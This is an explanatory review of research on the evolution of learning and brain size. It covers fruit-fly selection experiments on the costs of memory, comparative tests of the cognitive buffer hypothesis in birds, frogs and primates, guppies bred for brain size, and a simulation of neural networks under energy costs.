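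Flies have at least two kinds of memory that survive a brief chilling. Long-term memory forms after training sessions separated by rests and requires the fly to make new proteins. Anesthesia-resistant memory forms even without rests and does not require new proteins. In *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila* (2005), Mery and Kawecki also found that flies that formed long-term memories became less able to withstand extreme stress such as drying out, while forming anesthesia-resistant memories had no detectable effect. Burger and colleagues found no loss of resistance to drying out in lines that had merely evolved to learn better, so the harm seems to come from forming the memory, not from having the ability to form it.

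### Is learning what the flies were paying for?

Losses from using the ability to learn are easier to attribute to learning than losses from merely having it, because the trained and untrained flies came from the same lines. Measuring the second kind of loss requires comparing lines that have evolved apart for dozens of generations, and these may differ for reasons unrelated to learning.

Inbreeding could have weakened the larvae, because some of the populations had been small. Mery tested this by crossing different High-learning lines with each other, and did the same with the Low-learning lines. If each line had accumulated its own harmful genes through inbreeding, the hybrids should have competed better than their parents. They did almost exactly as well on every amount of food, so inbreeding did not cause the difference.

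Linked genes are harder to exclude. A gene variant that improves learning may sit close to a harmful one on the same chromosome, so selection for learning would spread both. Mery thinks this is unlikely because the founding population was large and had interbred for about 14 generations, which tends to break up such associations. The experiments that selected for long life and for tolerance of poor food strengthen his argument, since a chance association would have to produce the same trade-off under different kinds of selection. But they are not fully independent evidence, because the flies in the poor-food experiment also descended from a population caught in Basel.

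More likely, the same genes affect both traits. Many known mutations that alter learning in fruit flies also affect other parts of the body. In wild flies from a Pennsylvania orchard, learning ability evolves back and forth between spring and fall. This seems to be partly due to a gene called *couch potato*, whose variants also affect other traits. If a gene changes both memory and larval growth, selection for memory will change growth, even if a better memory uses no extra food.

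Mery's crosses give a reason to doubt that learning and competitive ability are tightly linked. The hybrids between High-learning lines responded to training about 40% less than the original lines had, which suggests that the lines had improved through partly different genes. Kawecki and Mery called these responses "genetically idiosyncratic" in the title of a 2006 paper. Yet the hybrids did not regain any ability to compete for food. If exactly the same gene variants had caused both changes, and had affected both traits in the same way, losing some of the learning should have restored some of the competitive ability. The evidence is only suggestive, because Mery measured learning in the hybrids and the original lines at different generations, and a variant can be recessive for one trait but not for another.

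Laboratory conditions probably affected how much the flies lost. In the original experiment, larvae had plenty of food and adults bred 14 days after they were laid as eggs, so there was little selection against larvae that competed poorly when food was scarce or adults that died early. The controls lived under the same conditions, so the conditions alone cannot explain why the High-learning lines were worse off. But they may have allowed learning to improve despite losses that would have been too harmful in the wild. That would help explain why wild flies have not already evolved to learn as well as the selected lines, even though the necessary genetic variation exists.

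Flies use learning outside small cages. *Drosophila rely on learning while foraging under semi-natural conditions* reports that earlier experience with good and bad food influenced which odor flies approached when they searched for food in a greenhouse. The effect was about as large as in the laboratory egg-laying test. Earlier field studies had given mixed results, and most could not separate learning about quality from attraction to familiar food.

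Later selection experiments have not always repeated the original results. Kolss and Kawecki also tried to select for learning in half of their populations, by breeding only from flies that avoided the odor paired with shaking. After 17 or 18 rounds, those populations learned no better than the rest. The experiment therefore could not show whether flies can evolve to learn well and tolerate poor food at the same time, which was one of its aims. One possible reason is that the founding flies had less variation left, because they came from lines that had spent about 100 generations in the laboratory at a population size of around 150. Kawecki's review, *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, lists two older experiments that did improve learning, one with electric shock as the punishment and one with sugar as the reward.

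The costs may also differ between species. In *What are the costs of learning?* (2019), Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues reported that fast associative learning in a parasitoid wasp involved modest trade-offs, and that constitutive costs, which an animal bears whether or not it uses the ability, did not determine the overall cost. Genomic work could help show whether learning and its apparent costs share a cause. Dunlap's laboratory had kept evolved fly populations to study the costs of learning and differences in gene expression, but lost them when it shut down during the pandemic, according to *experimental evolution of cognition*, a page on its site Cognition on the Wing. The group is still analyzing the data it had collected.

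### Better at one lesson or at many?

The flies were selected for remembering which of two fruits was bitter, but their improvement was not limited to those fruits. At generation 43, they also outperformed the controls when the choice was between apple and tomato, which had not been used in their selection.

In *Experimental evolution of olfactory memory in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery, Pont and colleagues (2007) gave flies from the same lines a less familiar problem after more than 100 generations of selection. The flies smelled one odor while a machine shook them, then a second odor without shaking, and later chose between the two in a T-shaped maze. The punishment and the behavior were new, and so was the kind of learning, because the flies only had to associate two events instead of discovering the bad option through their own actions.

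The High-learning lines did better 20 minutes after one round of training, but three rounds in a row removed the difference, much as repeated sessions had in the fruit test. They also did better two and a half hours after five rounds, and a day after five rounds with rests, although they had never needed to remember anything for a whole day during selection. The advantage remained when the researchers briefly chilled the flies to erase the more fragile forms of memory, so it came mainly from the durable forms.

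Selection had thus improved a fairly general ability to associate odors with unpleasant events, though not in the same way in every line. Lines with better anesthesia-resistant memory tended to have worse long-term memory, with a correlation across the seven lines of −0.75 in one experiment and −0.89 in another six generations later. Mery also mentions unpublished results in which the High-learning lines learned better from a sugar reward. All of this is associative learning, and none of the tests required a fly to work out a new action or compare plans.

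Flies can also evolve to learn better from one kind of cue than another. To study why animals learn some associations more easily than others, Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, varied the reliability of odors and colors independently, so that in some populations only one of them was a good guide. After 40 generations, flies from environments with reliable odors learned better about odors than about colors, and the reverse was true of flies from environments with reliable colors. How general an evolved learning ability is therefore depends partly on which cues were reliable.

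### Did learning evolve where theory predicted?

Mery and Kawecki's original experiment favored learning as strongly as possible, but it did not vary the conditions that matter in Stephens's 1991 model. Dunlap and Stephens varied them in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (2009) by separating change into two quantities. One is how reliably an individual's experience identifies the best action. The other, which they call fixity, is how consistently the same action is best over evolutionary time.

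A simple version shows why both matter. Suppose that orange is the better choice in a fraction *f* of generations, with *f* at least one half, and that a fly's experience points to the better fruit with probability *r*. A fly that always chooses orange is right with probability *f*, and a fly that follows its experience is right with probability *r*. If being right is worth *b*, learning pays when

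*b* × (*r* − *f*) > *c*.

With *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.6, selection favors learning if it lowers fitness by less than 0.3*b*. With *r* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.95, selection favors the inherited preference even if learning doesn't lower fitness at all. Fixity plays much the same role here as persistence between generations does in Stephens's model, and reliability plays much the same role as persistence within generations.

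Dunlap and Stephens varied reliability and fixity across fly populations for 30 generations. Dunlap's doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), reports that the combination of the two determined whether learning evolved, as the theory had predicted. This strongly supports the logic of the model because the researchers set the pattern of change themselves rather than inferring it from a species' history. The experiment does not establish how often wild animals encounter the combinations that favor learning.

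One result in Mery's thesis seems to contradict the prediction. He selected flies for the same fruit in every generation, which makes an inherited preference completely dependable, and let some populations use quinine as a guide. Those populations still evolved better learning, despite its drawbacks. This is probably because the flies did not start with the right inherited preference. Untrained flies from the founding stock laid eggs on both fruits, with only a moderate bias toward orange, so flies that could learn had an immediate advantage. The model compares learning with an inherited response that selection has already perfected, but perfecting it takes time. Learning also sped up the evolution of the inherited preference in some cases and slowed it in others.

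Interactions with other flies may also help maintain learning. Zimmer (2014) reported on an experiment in which Brian Hollis and Kawecki forced males into monogamy, so that they no longer had to compete for mates. After a few dozen generations, the flies had become worse at learning. In an earlier experiment that Kawecki reviews, males became better at recognizing unreceptive females in populations where the sexes mixed for two weeks in each generation than in populations where they mixed for only 18 hours. The monogamous flies may have lost their ability because it reduced their fitness, or because selection no longer maintained it. Both experiments changed the flies' mating conditions but not their physical environment, so social conditions can favor learning, as can a variable food supply or climate.

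## Did variable environments select for larger brains?

The fruit-fly experiments tracked learning over dozens of generations under controlled conditions. The differences between a raven and a grouse took far longer to arise, so biologists study them by comparing living species. Researchers have given the same learning test to only a few species, so most comparative studies use relative brain size as a stand-in for behavioral flexibility. Relative brain size is an animal's brain size compared with what is usual for its body weight.

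The main idea under test is the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which Allman and colleagues proposed in 1993. Sol, Ducatez and Sayol (2016), in the *Encyclopedia of Evolutionary Psychological Science*, define it as the claim that large brains evolved mainly because coping with environmental change through behavior helps animals survive. According to the hypothesis, when conditions vary, an animal with a larger brain can invent new behaviors or adjust old ones, so it survives better than its rivals, and selection enlarges the brain over generations. Richard Potts's "variability selection" applies a related idea to human ancestors.

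Each link in the chain needs its own evidence, because a correlation between brain size and climate would be consistent with the whole chain but could also have other causes.

### Why a large brain might not pay

Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, up to 20% of the body's total in humans according to Mettke-Hofmann's *Cognitive ecology* (2014). According to the rival expensive brain hypothesis, a larger brain can evolve only if the animal takes in more energy or spends less on something else. Since the brain needs energy in the lean season too, seasonal food shortages should keep brains small.

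Common shrews have smaller brains in winter. Biologists have usually explained this as a way of saving energy when food is poor, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Profound seasonal changes in brain size and architecture in the common shrew* reports that the region that changes most, the thalamus, is among those that use the least energy per gram.

The energy a brain uses should be a heavier burden for cold-blooded animals. Luo, Zhong and colleagues (2017), in *Seasonality and brain size are negatively associated in frogs*, point out that a gram of brain uses about as much energy in a cold-blooded animal as in a warm-blooded one, but a cold-blooded animal's whole body uses less than a tenth as much as a warm-blooded animal's. On those figures, a brain that used 2% of a warm-blooded animal's energy would use more than 20% in a cold-blooded animal of the same size.

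The two hypotheses can both be true. Extra brain tissue is worth having when

benefit of more flexible behavior > loss from having to feed the extra tissue.

A harsher lean season can increase both the benefit and the loss from having a larger brain. If the benefit rises faster, brains should be larger in seasonal places, and if the loss rises faster, they should be smaller. Similar environments could therefore have opposite effects on brain size in birds and frogs. Because the two hypotheses together fit a correlation in either direction, a correlation is informative only if researchers predict its direction beforehand or also test the steps linking seasonality to brain size.

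### Do animals with larger brains cope better?

One of those steps is from larger brains to more flexible behavior. In *Technical innovations drive the relationship between innovativeness and residual brain size*, Overington, Morand-Ferron and colleagues (2009) compared the relative brain size of birds with how often observers had reported them finding food in new ways. The two were correlated, mainly because of technical innovations rather than eating new foods. Benson-Amram and colleagues (2016) reported that brain size predicts problem-solving in mammalian carnivores.

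It is harder to test whether flexibility then helps animals survive. Releasing animals on unfamiliar continents as an experiment would be informative but rarely ethical. However, people have done so many times for other reasons. *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* (Sol, Bacher and colleagues, 2008) uses records of 446 introductions, each at least 20 years old, of 66 mammal species. It counts an introduction as a success if it led to a lasting population, and 343 did.

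Relative brain size predicted success, but body weight and absolute brain weight did not. After the researchers allowed for other influences, the estimated effect of relative brain size on the log-odds of success was 1.94 (standard error 0.64). If brain size made no difference, an effect at least that large would turn up by chance about once in 200 such analyses (*P* = 0.005). The number of animals released also had a strong effect. The brain effect remained, though with weaker support (*P* = 0.045), when the researchers left out species with only one introduction and the deer genus *Cervus*, which people had introduced most often.

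The result matched an earlier one from 645 introductions of 195 bird species. In *Smart Moves*, Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011) found the same pattern in amphibians and reptiles in six of seven regions, but in Australasia smaller-brained species did better. They suggest that scarce resources there may make a large brain too much of a burden, as the expensive brain hypothesis would predict, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

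Other groups do not fit the pattern. Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* describes John Drake's analysis of 39 introduced fish species, in which success depended on parental investment and fecundity. Among parrots seen in the continental United States, *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* found no evidence that larger-brained species were more likely to establish breeding populations (*P* = 0.34). Success depended instead on how long ago people had introduced them. That analysis was simple and left out the number of birds released. Parrots also all have fairly large brains, so the differences among species may have been too small to detect an effect.

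Species introductions mostly test how animals cope with novelty, whereas the cognitive buffer hypothesis is usually about variability. A rabbit on a new island may meet predators and plants that its ancestors never met. A large brain could help it there even if that brain evolved in a stable forest for some other reason.

Survival in an animal's usual habitat is a more direct test of the hypothesis. In *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*, Sol, Székely and colleagues (2007) compared adult death rates in more than 300 wild populations of 220 bird species and found lower rates in species with relatively larger brains. These species also live longer, according to *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds*.

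But the cause could run the other way, since a longer life makes learning more worthwhile and so could favor a larger brain. *A synergistic approach explains the evolutionary connection between brain size and longevity* (Silva, 2020) describes how Jiménez-Ortega and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with path analysis, which compares how well different causal diagrams fit the same correlations. The best-fitting diagram had a direct link from brain size to longevity. This favors the cognitive buffer hypothesis, but path analysis compares only the diagrams that researchers propose, so it cannot rule out a cause missing from all of them.

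### Are brains larger where conditions vary more?

In *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016) measured the brain volume of 4,744 museum specimens from 1,217 species by filling the skulls with lead shot and then pouring it into a syringe. They used 15 years of satellite images to estimate how much the greenness of vegetation varied across each species' range, both within and between years, and how long snow lay on the ground. Their main analysis covered the 835 species that stay in one region all year.

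Because the measures of variation overlapped, the researchers combined them into two scores. One mainly reflects the seasonal, snowy and changeable conditions of high latitudes. The other mainly reflects differences between years at lower latitudes, such as occasional droughts. They then fitted the equation

log(brain size) = constant + 0.59 × log(body size) + 0.04 × (first score) + 0.02 × (second score),

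with a correction for the fact that related species resemble each other. Both scores had a statistically clear effect, but it was small. For two birds of the same weight, an increase of one standard deviation in the first score corresponds to a brain about 4% larger. The two scores together account for about 4% of the variation in brain size that remains after allowing for body size.

The relationship was stronger in some groups. In owls it explained 44% of the variation, though that figure comes from only 21 species. It did not appear in the Galliformes, the order that includes grouse and pheasants. Sayol and colleagues suggest that some of these birds survive winter by reducing their metabolism and eating poor but dependable food, such as conifer needles. A bird that can do this has less need to find new kinds of food.

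Migration is another way to reduce variation in food. Birds that leave for the winter had smaller brains than residents, particularly if they traveled far. This fits the cognitive buffer hypothesis, but also the idea that long flights leave less energy for brain tissue. Earlier reconstructions of bird evolution had suggested that migrants' brains shrank, so this difference does not show that residents' brains grew.

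Frogs show the reverse pattern. Luo and colleagues collected 171 males of 30 species in the Hengduan Mountains of China and found relatively smaller brains where temperature varied more during the year. Variation in rainfall and the length of the dry season had no clear effect. The evidence for the temperature effect is weaker than the *P* value of 0.048 reported for their simplest analysis suggests, because the test statistic they give, 1.91, would normally correspond to about 0.07 with so few species. The effect also appeared in an analysis that included all three climate measures.

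A larger study supports the same conclusion. In *How hibernation in frogs drives brain and reproductive evolution in opposite directions*, Liao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) compared 116 species of frogs and toads. They measured the temperature at which each species stops being active and used weather records to estimate how long it is inactive each year, which ranged from less than a day to about 250 days. Species with longer inactive periods had smaller brains for their body length, more body fat and larger testes. The correlation with brain size was −0.31, so inactivity accounts for about 10% of the remaining variation in brain size.

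A frog that spends the winter underground has little use for clever ways to find winter food, so smaller brains could reflect either a greater need to save energy or a smaller benefit from flexibility. The choice of success measure also matters, because larger-brained amphibians and reptiles were generally better at settling in new places, but that does not mean seasonal climates led frogs to evolve larger brains.

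Lemurs and monkeys show that the difference is not simply between warm-blooded and cold-blooded animals. Mettke-Hofmann summarizes work by van Woerden and colleagues, who found smaller brains in more seasonal habitats among lemurs and their relatives, and also among the monkeys and apes of Africa and Asia. Among these monkeys and apes, however, larger-brained species were better at evening out their food supply.

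These studies measure such buffering by subtracting the seasonality of an animal's net energy intake from the seasonality of its environment (Graber, van Schaik and Isler, 2016). If the food in a forest varied by 60% over the year and a monkey's energy intake varied by only 20%, the monkey's buffering would be 40 percentage points. Large brains could therefore help primates cope with seasonal food even while seasonal food limits brain size. A correlation between brain size and climate alone would hide this benefit of large brains.

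*Hominin geographical range dynamics and relative brain size*, a study of living primates meant to help explain how early humans spread, found no relationship in either direction between relative brain size and the seasonality of a species' range. This was true of all primates together and of each major group. Averages over a whole range may be too coarse, because they leave out what the animals eat there. Sayol and colleagues add that most primates live in fairly mild tropical places.

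### Which came first?

The correlation is best established in birds, but even there it doesn't show whether large brains evolved before or after birds moved into variable habitats. Carlos Botero had found that mockingbirds in variable habitats sing more elaborate songs, which he took as a sign of learning ability. He later realized that variable habitats might have made the birds better learners, or that good learners might have moved into variable habitats. Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero (2017), in *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds*, tested these two possibilities separately from whether large brains help at all.

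To test for a benefit, the researchers used the North American Breeding Bird Survey. Since 1966, volunteers have followed set routes each breeding season, stopping at fixed points for three minutes to count every bird they see or hear. The researchers calculated how stable the populations of more than 100 species had been, adjusted for influences such as clutch size and migration, and compared the results with records of climate and plant growth. Where conditions changed a lot, species with relatively large brains had more stable populations than species with small ones. This is better evidence for the buffering mechanism than a correlation between brain size and habitat, because it concerns what happens to populations when conditions change.

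The researchers then used a worldwide family tree of birds, along with the brain sizes and habitats of living species, to estimate when large brains had evolved and when lineages had moved into places with variable temperature and rainfall. If variability drives the evolution of larger brains, large brains should arise more often in lineages that already live in variable places. If large brains help birds colonize such places, large-brained lineages should move into them more often.

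The evidence supported colonization. Large brains were about equally likely to evolve in stable and variable habitats, but species that already had large brains were more likely to move into variable ones. Fristoe writes in *Revealing the colonizing brain*, his account of the work, that the result surprised the team, which had expected to complete the case for the cognitive buffer hypothesis.

Colonization alone could produce the correlation. Suppose that in each period, 2% of small-brained lineages become large-brained and 2% of large-brained lineages become small-brained, whatever their habitat. In the same period, 3% of large-brained lineages in stable habitats move to variable ones, compared with 1% of small-brained lineages, and 2% of all lineages in variable habitats move back. Once the proportions settle, about 57% of lineages in variable habitats have large brains, compared with 44%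 in stable habitats, even though living in a variable habitat never made a lineage more likely to become large-brained. This fits Staddon's description of a niche as a filter rather than a creator.

Sayol and colleagues had interpreted the history of bird brains differently. They grouped species by latitude and migration, then fitted models in which natural selection pulls each group toward its own optimal brain size. In the best-fitting model, the optimum was larger for residents of temperate regions than for residents of the tropics, as expected if brains grew after birds moved to more seasonal places. But this difference doesn't establish how large the first arrivals' brains were, and Sayol and colleagues acknowledged that the temperate residents' ancestors might already have had large brains. Fristoe and colleagues tested the order of events more directly.

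It also has limits, because the researchers had to infer the habitats of extinct ancestors mainly from living birds. Finding no difference between stable and variable habitats also does not prove that none existed. Variability could help preserve large brains without having created them, though Sayol and colleagues argue that an organ that needs so much energy would be unlikely to persist in a variable place unless it was useful there. They think both accounts can be true, since variable places could keep out small-brained species and also favor larger brains in the species that stay.

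Variable climates may not have produced the large brains of ravens and parrots. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Which came first*, Botero notes that many large-brained parrots live in South and Central American rainforests, where the climate is very stable. Many of them eat seeds and fruits that contain toxins, so they have to vary their diet and keep track of where and when different foods are available. Their environment may therefore be complicated even though its climate is steady. This resembles Dridi and Lehmann's model, in which a large set of stimuli can favor learning even if the set never changes.

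Variable environments do not always filter out small-brained birds either. Ptarmigans, a kind of grouse, have small brains and live in northern Alaska. Botero suggests that they became "sturdy rather than smart". In *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, Fristoe and Botero (2019) found that brain sizes among birds in variable habitats generally fall into two clusters, one large and one small, instead of shifting upward as a whole. Averaging over all birds would obscure this split, which may be one reason Sayol and colleagues' overall correlation was so weak.

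### What relative brain size can and cannot measure

All these results depend on relative brain size being a reasonable guide to cognition. Botero calls it "a noisy metric" but one of the better ones for comparing many species, and thinks it works better for birds than for mammals. Mettke-Hofmann notes that absolute brain size is the better guide in primates. Correcting for body size may therefore remove useful information from a study of monkeys, even if it improves a study of birds.

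Brains of the same weight can also differ in their number of nerve cells and the relative size of their regions. Bird brains contain, on average, about twice as many nerve cells as primate brains of the same mass. In *Brain size variation along altitudinal gradients in the Asiatic Toad (Bufo gargarizans)*, toads from higher altitudes had smaller brains for their size, but the telencephalon, a region that biologists often link to flexible behavior, took up a larger share. Luo and colleagues found no such change in their frogs. Frogs from variable climates instead had a disproportionately small optic tectum, the region that processes vision. It is hard to say how much flexibility either animal lost, if any.

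Sol and colleagues defend measuring whole brains in their study of introduced mammals. Dealing with a new environment takes perception, movement and decision-making, which involve many brain regions, and the largest regions tend to grow with the whole brain. They also lacked data on the separate regions for most species, and say their results cannot show which measure is best.

The correction for body size causes a further problem. Researchers usually plot the logarithm of brain size against the logarithm of body size, fit a line, and use each species' distance from the line as its relative brain size. When species differ greatly in weight, the slope of the line can change which ones count as large-brained. Suppose one animal weighs 100 times as much as another and has a brain 18 times as large. With a slope of 0.59, the figure for Sayol and colleagues' birds, its brain should be only about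 15 times as large, so the heavier animal counts as relatively large-brained. With a slope of 0.667, which Sol and colleagues calculated for mammals, it should be almost 22 times as large, so the same animal counts as relatively small-brained.

Slopes also differ within birds and within mammals, so a single line can misclassify whole groups. Sol and colleagues therefore calculated relative brain size in two ways, first using a separate line for each order of mammals and then using differences between related species on the family tree. The two measures had a correlation of 0.80, so they ranked some species differently, but both led to the same conclusion about introductions.

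The family tree matters because related species are not independent pieces of evidence. If one large-brained ancestor moved north and left 50 descendant species, they would count as one event, not 50. The correction depends on the tree's accuracy, and biologists are unsure of many branches. Sayol and colleagues repeated their analysis with 100 plausible trees and got much the same result each time. They also got the same result without the 146 species that had no genetic data. Errors in the tree are therefore unlikely to explain their correlation, although inferring the order of past events depends more on an accurate tree than detecting a correlation does.

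Conclusions can also depend on what else the researchers measured. *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds* covered 1,886 species and found that brain size was strongly linked to development. Birds that hatch helpless have larger brains than birds that can soon look after themselves. Grouse chicks can soon look after themselves, so development as well as diet may help explain why grouse have small brains. Sayol and colleagues' result held when they accounted for length of development, diet and several measures of social life, but these measures were available for only 242 of their species.

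*Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* found that in lemurs, lorises and tarsiers, group size, mating system and whether a species is active by day or night explained 65% of the variation in brain size left after accounting for body size. With only 28 species, a model with several predictors can fit partly by chance. Powell (2018), in *The evolution of brain size and structure in primates*, describes many competing hypotheses and no consensus. Comparisons between species may not resolve this on their own, because climate, diet, development and social life tend to vary together. Breeding one species for larger or smaller brains, as biologists have done with guppies, avoids much of that problem.

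## What happens when brain size and environmental change are varied by experiment?

Comparisons between living species don't show whether birds evolved larger brains in variable environments or large-brained birds moved into them, because nobody controlled where the birds' ancestors lived. Healy and Rowe (2006), in *A critique of comparative studies of brain size*, reviewed more than 50 such analyses and found problems with the data, with how researchers combined the data, and with assumptions about what a larger brain does.

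In an experiment, researchers decide which animals get larger brains, or which populations live in a changing world, so they know what came first. Biologists have bred guppies for brain size and then measured the fish's behavior. Computer scientists have changed a simulated world and measured how large the simulated brains became.

### Breeding guppies for larger and smaller brains

Because a guppy's brain can't be weighed while the fish is alive, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, let pairs breed, killed them and weighed their brains, and then decided which offspring to keep. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes the procedure, which started with three populations of 75 pairs descended from wild Trinidadian guppies. The researchers compared each parent's brain weight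 with the weight expected for its body length, and added the two differences to give the pair a score. In each population, offspring from the highest-scoring quarter of pairs founded a large-brained line, and offspring from the lowest-scoring quarter founded a small-brained line.

After two generations, the lines differed in relative brain size by 9.0% in females and 7.7% in males, according to *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*. Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020) report in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* that by the fifth generation the difference was 15.4%, and the large-brained fish had 11.9% more nerve cells.

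Kotrschal and colleagues gave females a learning test after the second generation. They put a card with two symbols at one side of the tank and a card with four at the other, and always put food on the side with the same number. In training, the symbols on the two-symbol card were twice as large, so the total symbol area was the same on both cards. In the test, all the symbols were the same size and there was no food. The researchers recorded which side each fish swam to first. Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones (*P* = 0.006).

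The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring. Large-brained females grow more slowly in their first ten weeks, and their smaller guts do not compensate by digesting food more efficiently. So in one species, a larger brain can bring both better learning and fewer offspring. Whether the benefit outweighs the loss depends on how much better learning helps the fish where they live.

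### Did the large-brained fish really learn better?

Healy and Rowe (2013), in *Costs and benefits of evolving a larger brain*, doubted that the test showed a cognitive difference. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, replied to five objections.

Two of these concerned food. Small-brained fish might not have eaten during training and so missed the lesson, or large-brained fish might have been hungrier and practiced more. Kotrschal and colleagues answered that the fish had no other food and all ate every day. In a separate experiment with 24 females, the two kinds of fish were about equally willing to eat an unfamiliar pellet. The daily eating rules out fasting, but it doesn't show that every fish also visited the side without food, which Healy and Rowe considered necessary for learning the difference.

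Large-brained fish might also have preferred one of the numbers before training, but untrained females from the same lines showed no clear difference in preference (*P* = 0.192). Healy and Rowe also questioned the change in symbol size between training and testing. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that changing the size is a standard way to stop fish from relying on it, and that the change might explain a failure to learn but not a difference between the lines.

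The remaining objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that large-brained fish might notice visual symbols more easily because the part of their brain that processes vision is larger. Kotrschal and colleagues pointed out that each region takes up the same share of the brain in both kinds of fish. But a larger brain with the same proportions still has a larger visual region, so better vision remains a possible explanation.

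Later tests make hunger and eyesight less likely explanations. In *Brain size affects performance in a reversal-learning test* (2017), females first learned which of two colors led to food, and then the researchers swapped the colors. Large-brained females were no better at the first task but did better after the swap. A fish that was merely hungrier or saw better should have had an advantage from the start. The benefit also extends beyond food rewards. In *A larger brain confers a benefit* (2014), Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues found that large-brained males were faster to learn a maze that led to females.

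But the lines differ in more than their brains. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size Reveals a Positive Genetic Correlation*, found that selection for larger brains also produced more proactive fish, and the males' sexual traits changed too. As with the fly lines, a gene that affects several traits could make one trait appear to cause another.

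*Yes, correct context is indeed the key* (Herczeg, Urszán and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which more than 4,800 of the guppies lived for six months in large enclosures with a natural predator, the pike cichlid. Large-brained females survived over 13% better than small-brained ones, but males gained no detectable benefit from larger brains. Large-brained males are more colorful, which may have canceled out any advantage in avoiding predators.

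### Faster relearning without a better strategy

A single reversal tests whether an animal can replace one association with another. Repeated reversals also give it a chance to learn more generally that when the usual color stops working, the other will work. An animal that learns this should make fewer mistakes with each reversal.

Boussard and colleagues tested 96 females from the seventh generation. Each fish had to push aside a red or a yellow disc to find a brine shrimp. After each fish had completed 30 trials over five days and rested for two, the researchers switched which color hid the shrimp. They made this switch ten times. With the first color, large-brained and small-brained females did about equally well, choosing correctly 98% and 93% of the time on the last day.

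Within each reversal, large-brained females improved faster. But both groups got worse from one reversal to the next, and on the last day of the final reversal they chose correctly only 68% and 63% of the time, so neither group seems to have learned the general rule.

Large-brained females also made more mistakes on the first trial after a swap. The two groups had performed about equally well before the two-day break, so Boussard and colleagues attribute the extra mistakes to better long-term memory of the old answer, which was now wrong. Mery and Kawecki suspected a similar problem in their flies, whose training alternated between two fruits.

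The extra brain tissue improved learning and memory, but there is no sign that it produced a new way of solving the problem. Boussard and colleagues think differences in brain size and nerve cells within one species may be too small to cause the larger differences in strategy found between species.

Results on coping with new surroundings are also mixed. Herczeg and colleagues (2018), in *Brain size predicts behavioural plasticity in guppies*, moved fish from planted tanks, where they had lived in groups, to bare tanks, where each lived alone and saw signs of a predator every day. Over 20 days, only the large-brained fish became more active, which suggests they got used to the harmless tank. But both large-brained and small-brained fish became less willing to take risks. Haave-Audet and colleagues objected that brain size is a poor guide to cognition and that getting used to the tank may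 not have been useful. In 2019, Herczeg and colleagues cited the nerve-cell counts and earlier learning tests to defend their interpretation, but accepted that the link between brain size and flexibility needs more targeted experiments.

### Charging simulated brains for their size

In all these experiments, researchers selected the fish with larger brains, so the results cannot show whether a variable environment would favor larger brains. Mitchell, Vega-Trejo and Kotrschal (2020), in *Experimental translocations to low predation lead to non-parallel increases*, instead studied guppies whose ancestors had been moved from a stream with many predators to four streams with few. After eight or nine years, relative brain size had increased, but not in the same way in every stream. However, the experiment changed the level of predation rather than how much the environment varied.

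Simulations let researchers directly control how much an environment changes. In *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025) evolved neural networks that moved around a 20 × 20 grid, eating or avoiding colored items. An edible item was worth +1 and a poisonous one −1. Each episode lasted 100 steps and had one to four seasons. Each season had a different pair of colors for edible and poisonous items.

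Every generation contained 150 networks. Each network learned for 1,000 episodes by reinforcement, in which rewards adjust the strength of a network's connections. The researchers then measured the networks' performance and bred the next generation from the best 15. Offspring inherited their parents' layout and starting connections, with mutations, but not what their parents had learned. Each run lasted 400 generations, and the researchers did 20 runs for each condition.

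They defined network size as the number of connections plus the number of units other than inputs, which was 254 at the start. In half of the experiments, every network lost 0.01 units of energy per step. In the other half, the loss depended on size:

energy lost per step = 0.01 × (current size / starting size).

A network of the original size therefore loses 1 unit per episode, the value of one edible item, and a network twice as large loses 2. Each extra connection is worth having only if it brings in at least 1/254 of an item per episode.

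The number of seasons made no significant difference to network size when size carried no penalty, but when it did, networks in worlds with more seasons were smaller. The rank correlation, rho, was −0.43, on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another. The table also shows how consistently networks grew over the generations in each world.

| Seasons | Net food compared with one season, when size has a cost | Growth trend when size is free (rho) | Growth trend when size has a cost (rho) |
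|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 2 | −1.46 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 3 | −2.02 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 4 | −3.56 | 0.60 | 0.003 |

Heesom-Green and colleagues interpret this as support for the expensive brain hypothesis over the cognitive buffer hypothesis, because networks in more seasonal worlds took in less food and so could support less tissue. Their statistical analysis links each item of food lost to a reduction of 14.5 in network size. For four seasons, that implies a network about 52 smaller. The total indirect effect they report, −102, is the sum for all three seasonal worlds.

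But their networks could not run out of energy and starve, and a network of a given size lost the same amount of energy however much it ate. A large network therefore outcompeted a small one whenever its extra food exceeded its extra energy loss, whether food was plentiful or scarce. The result suggests that additional connections brought in less food when there were more seasons, or that evolution was slower to find useful ones. It does not show that scarce food left networks with too little energy to maintain additional connections.

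The seasons were also an unusual kind of change. Within a run, each color was either always edible or always poisonous, so a network never had to unlearn anything. It could learn the four seasons as one world with eight colors, but it got only as much training as other networks got for two. The colors and their order also stayed the same across generations, so evolution could build some of the answers into the inherited connections. Adding seasons mainly made the task harder and did not necessarily make flexibility more useful.

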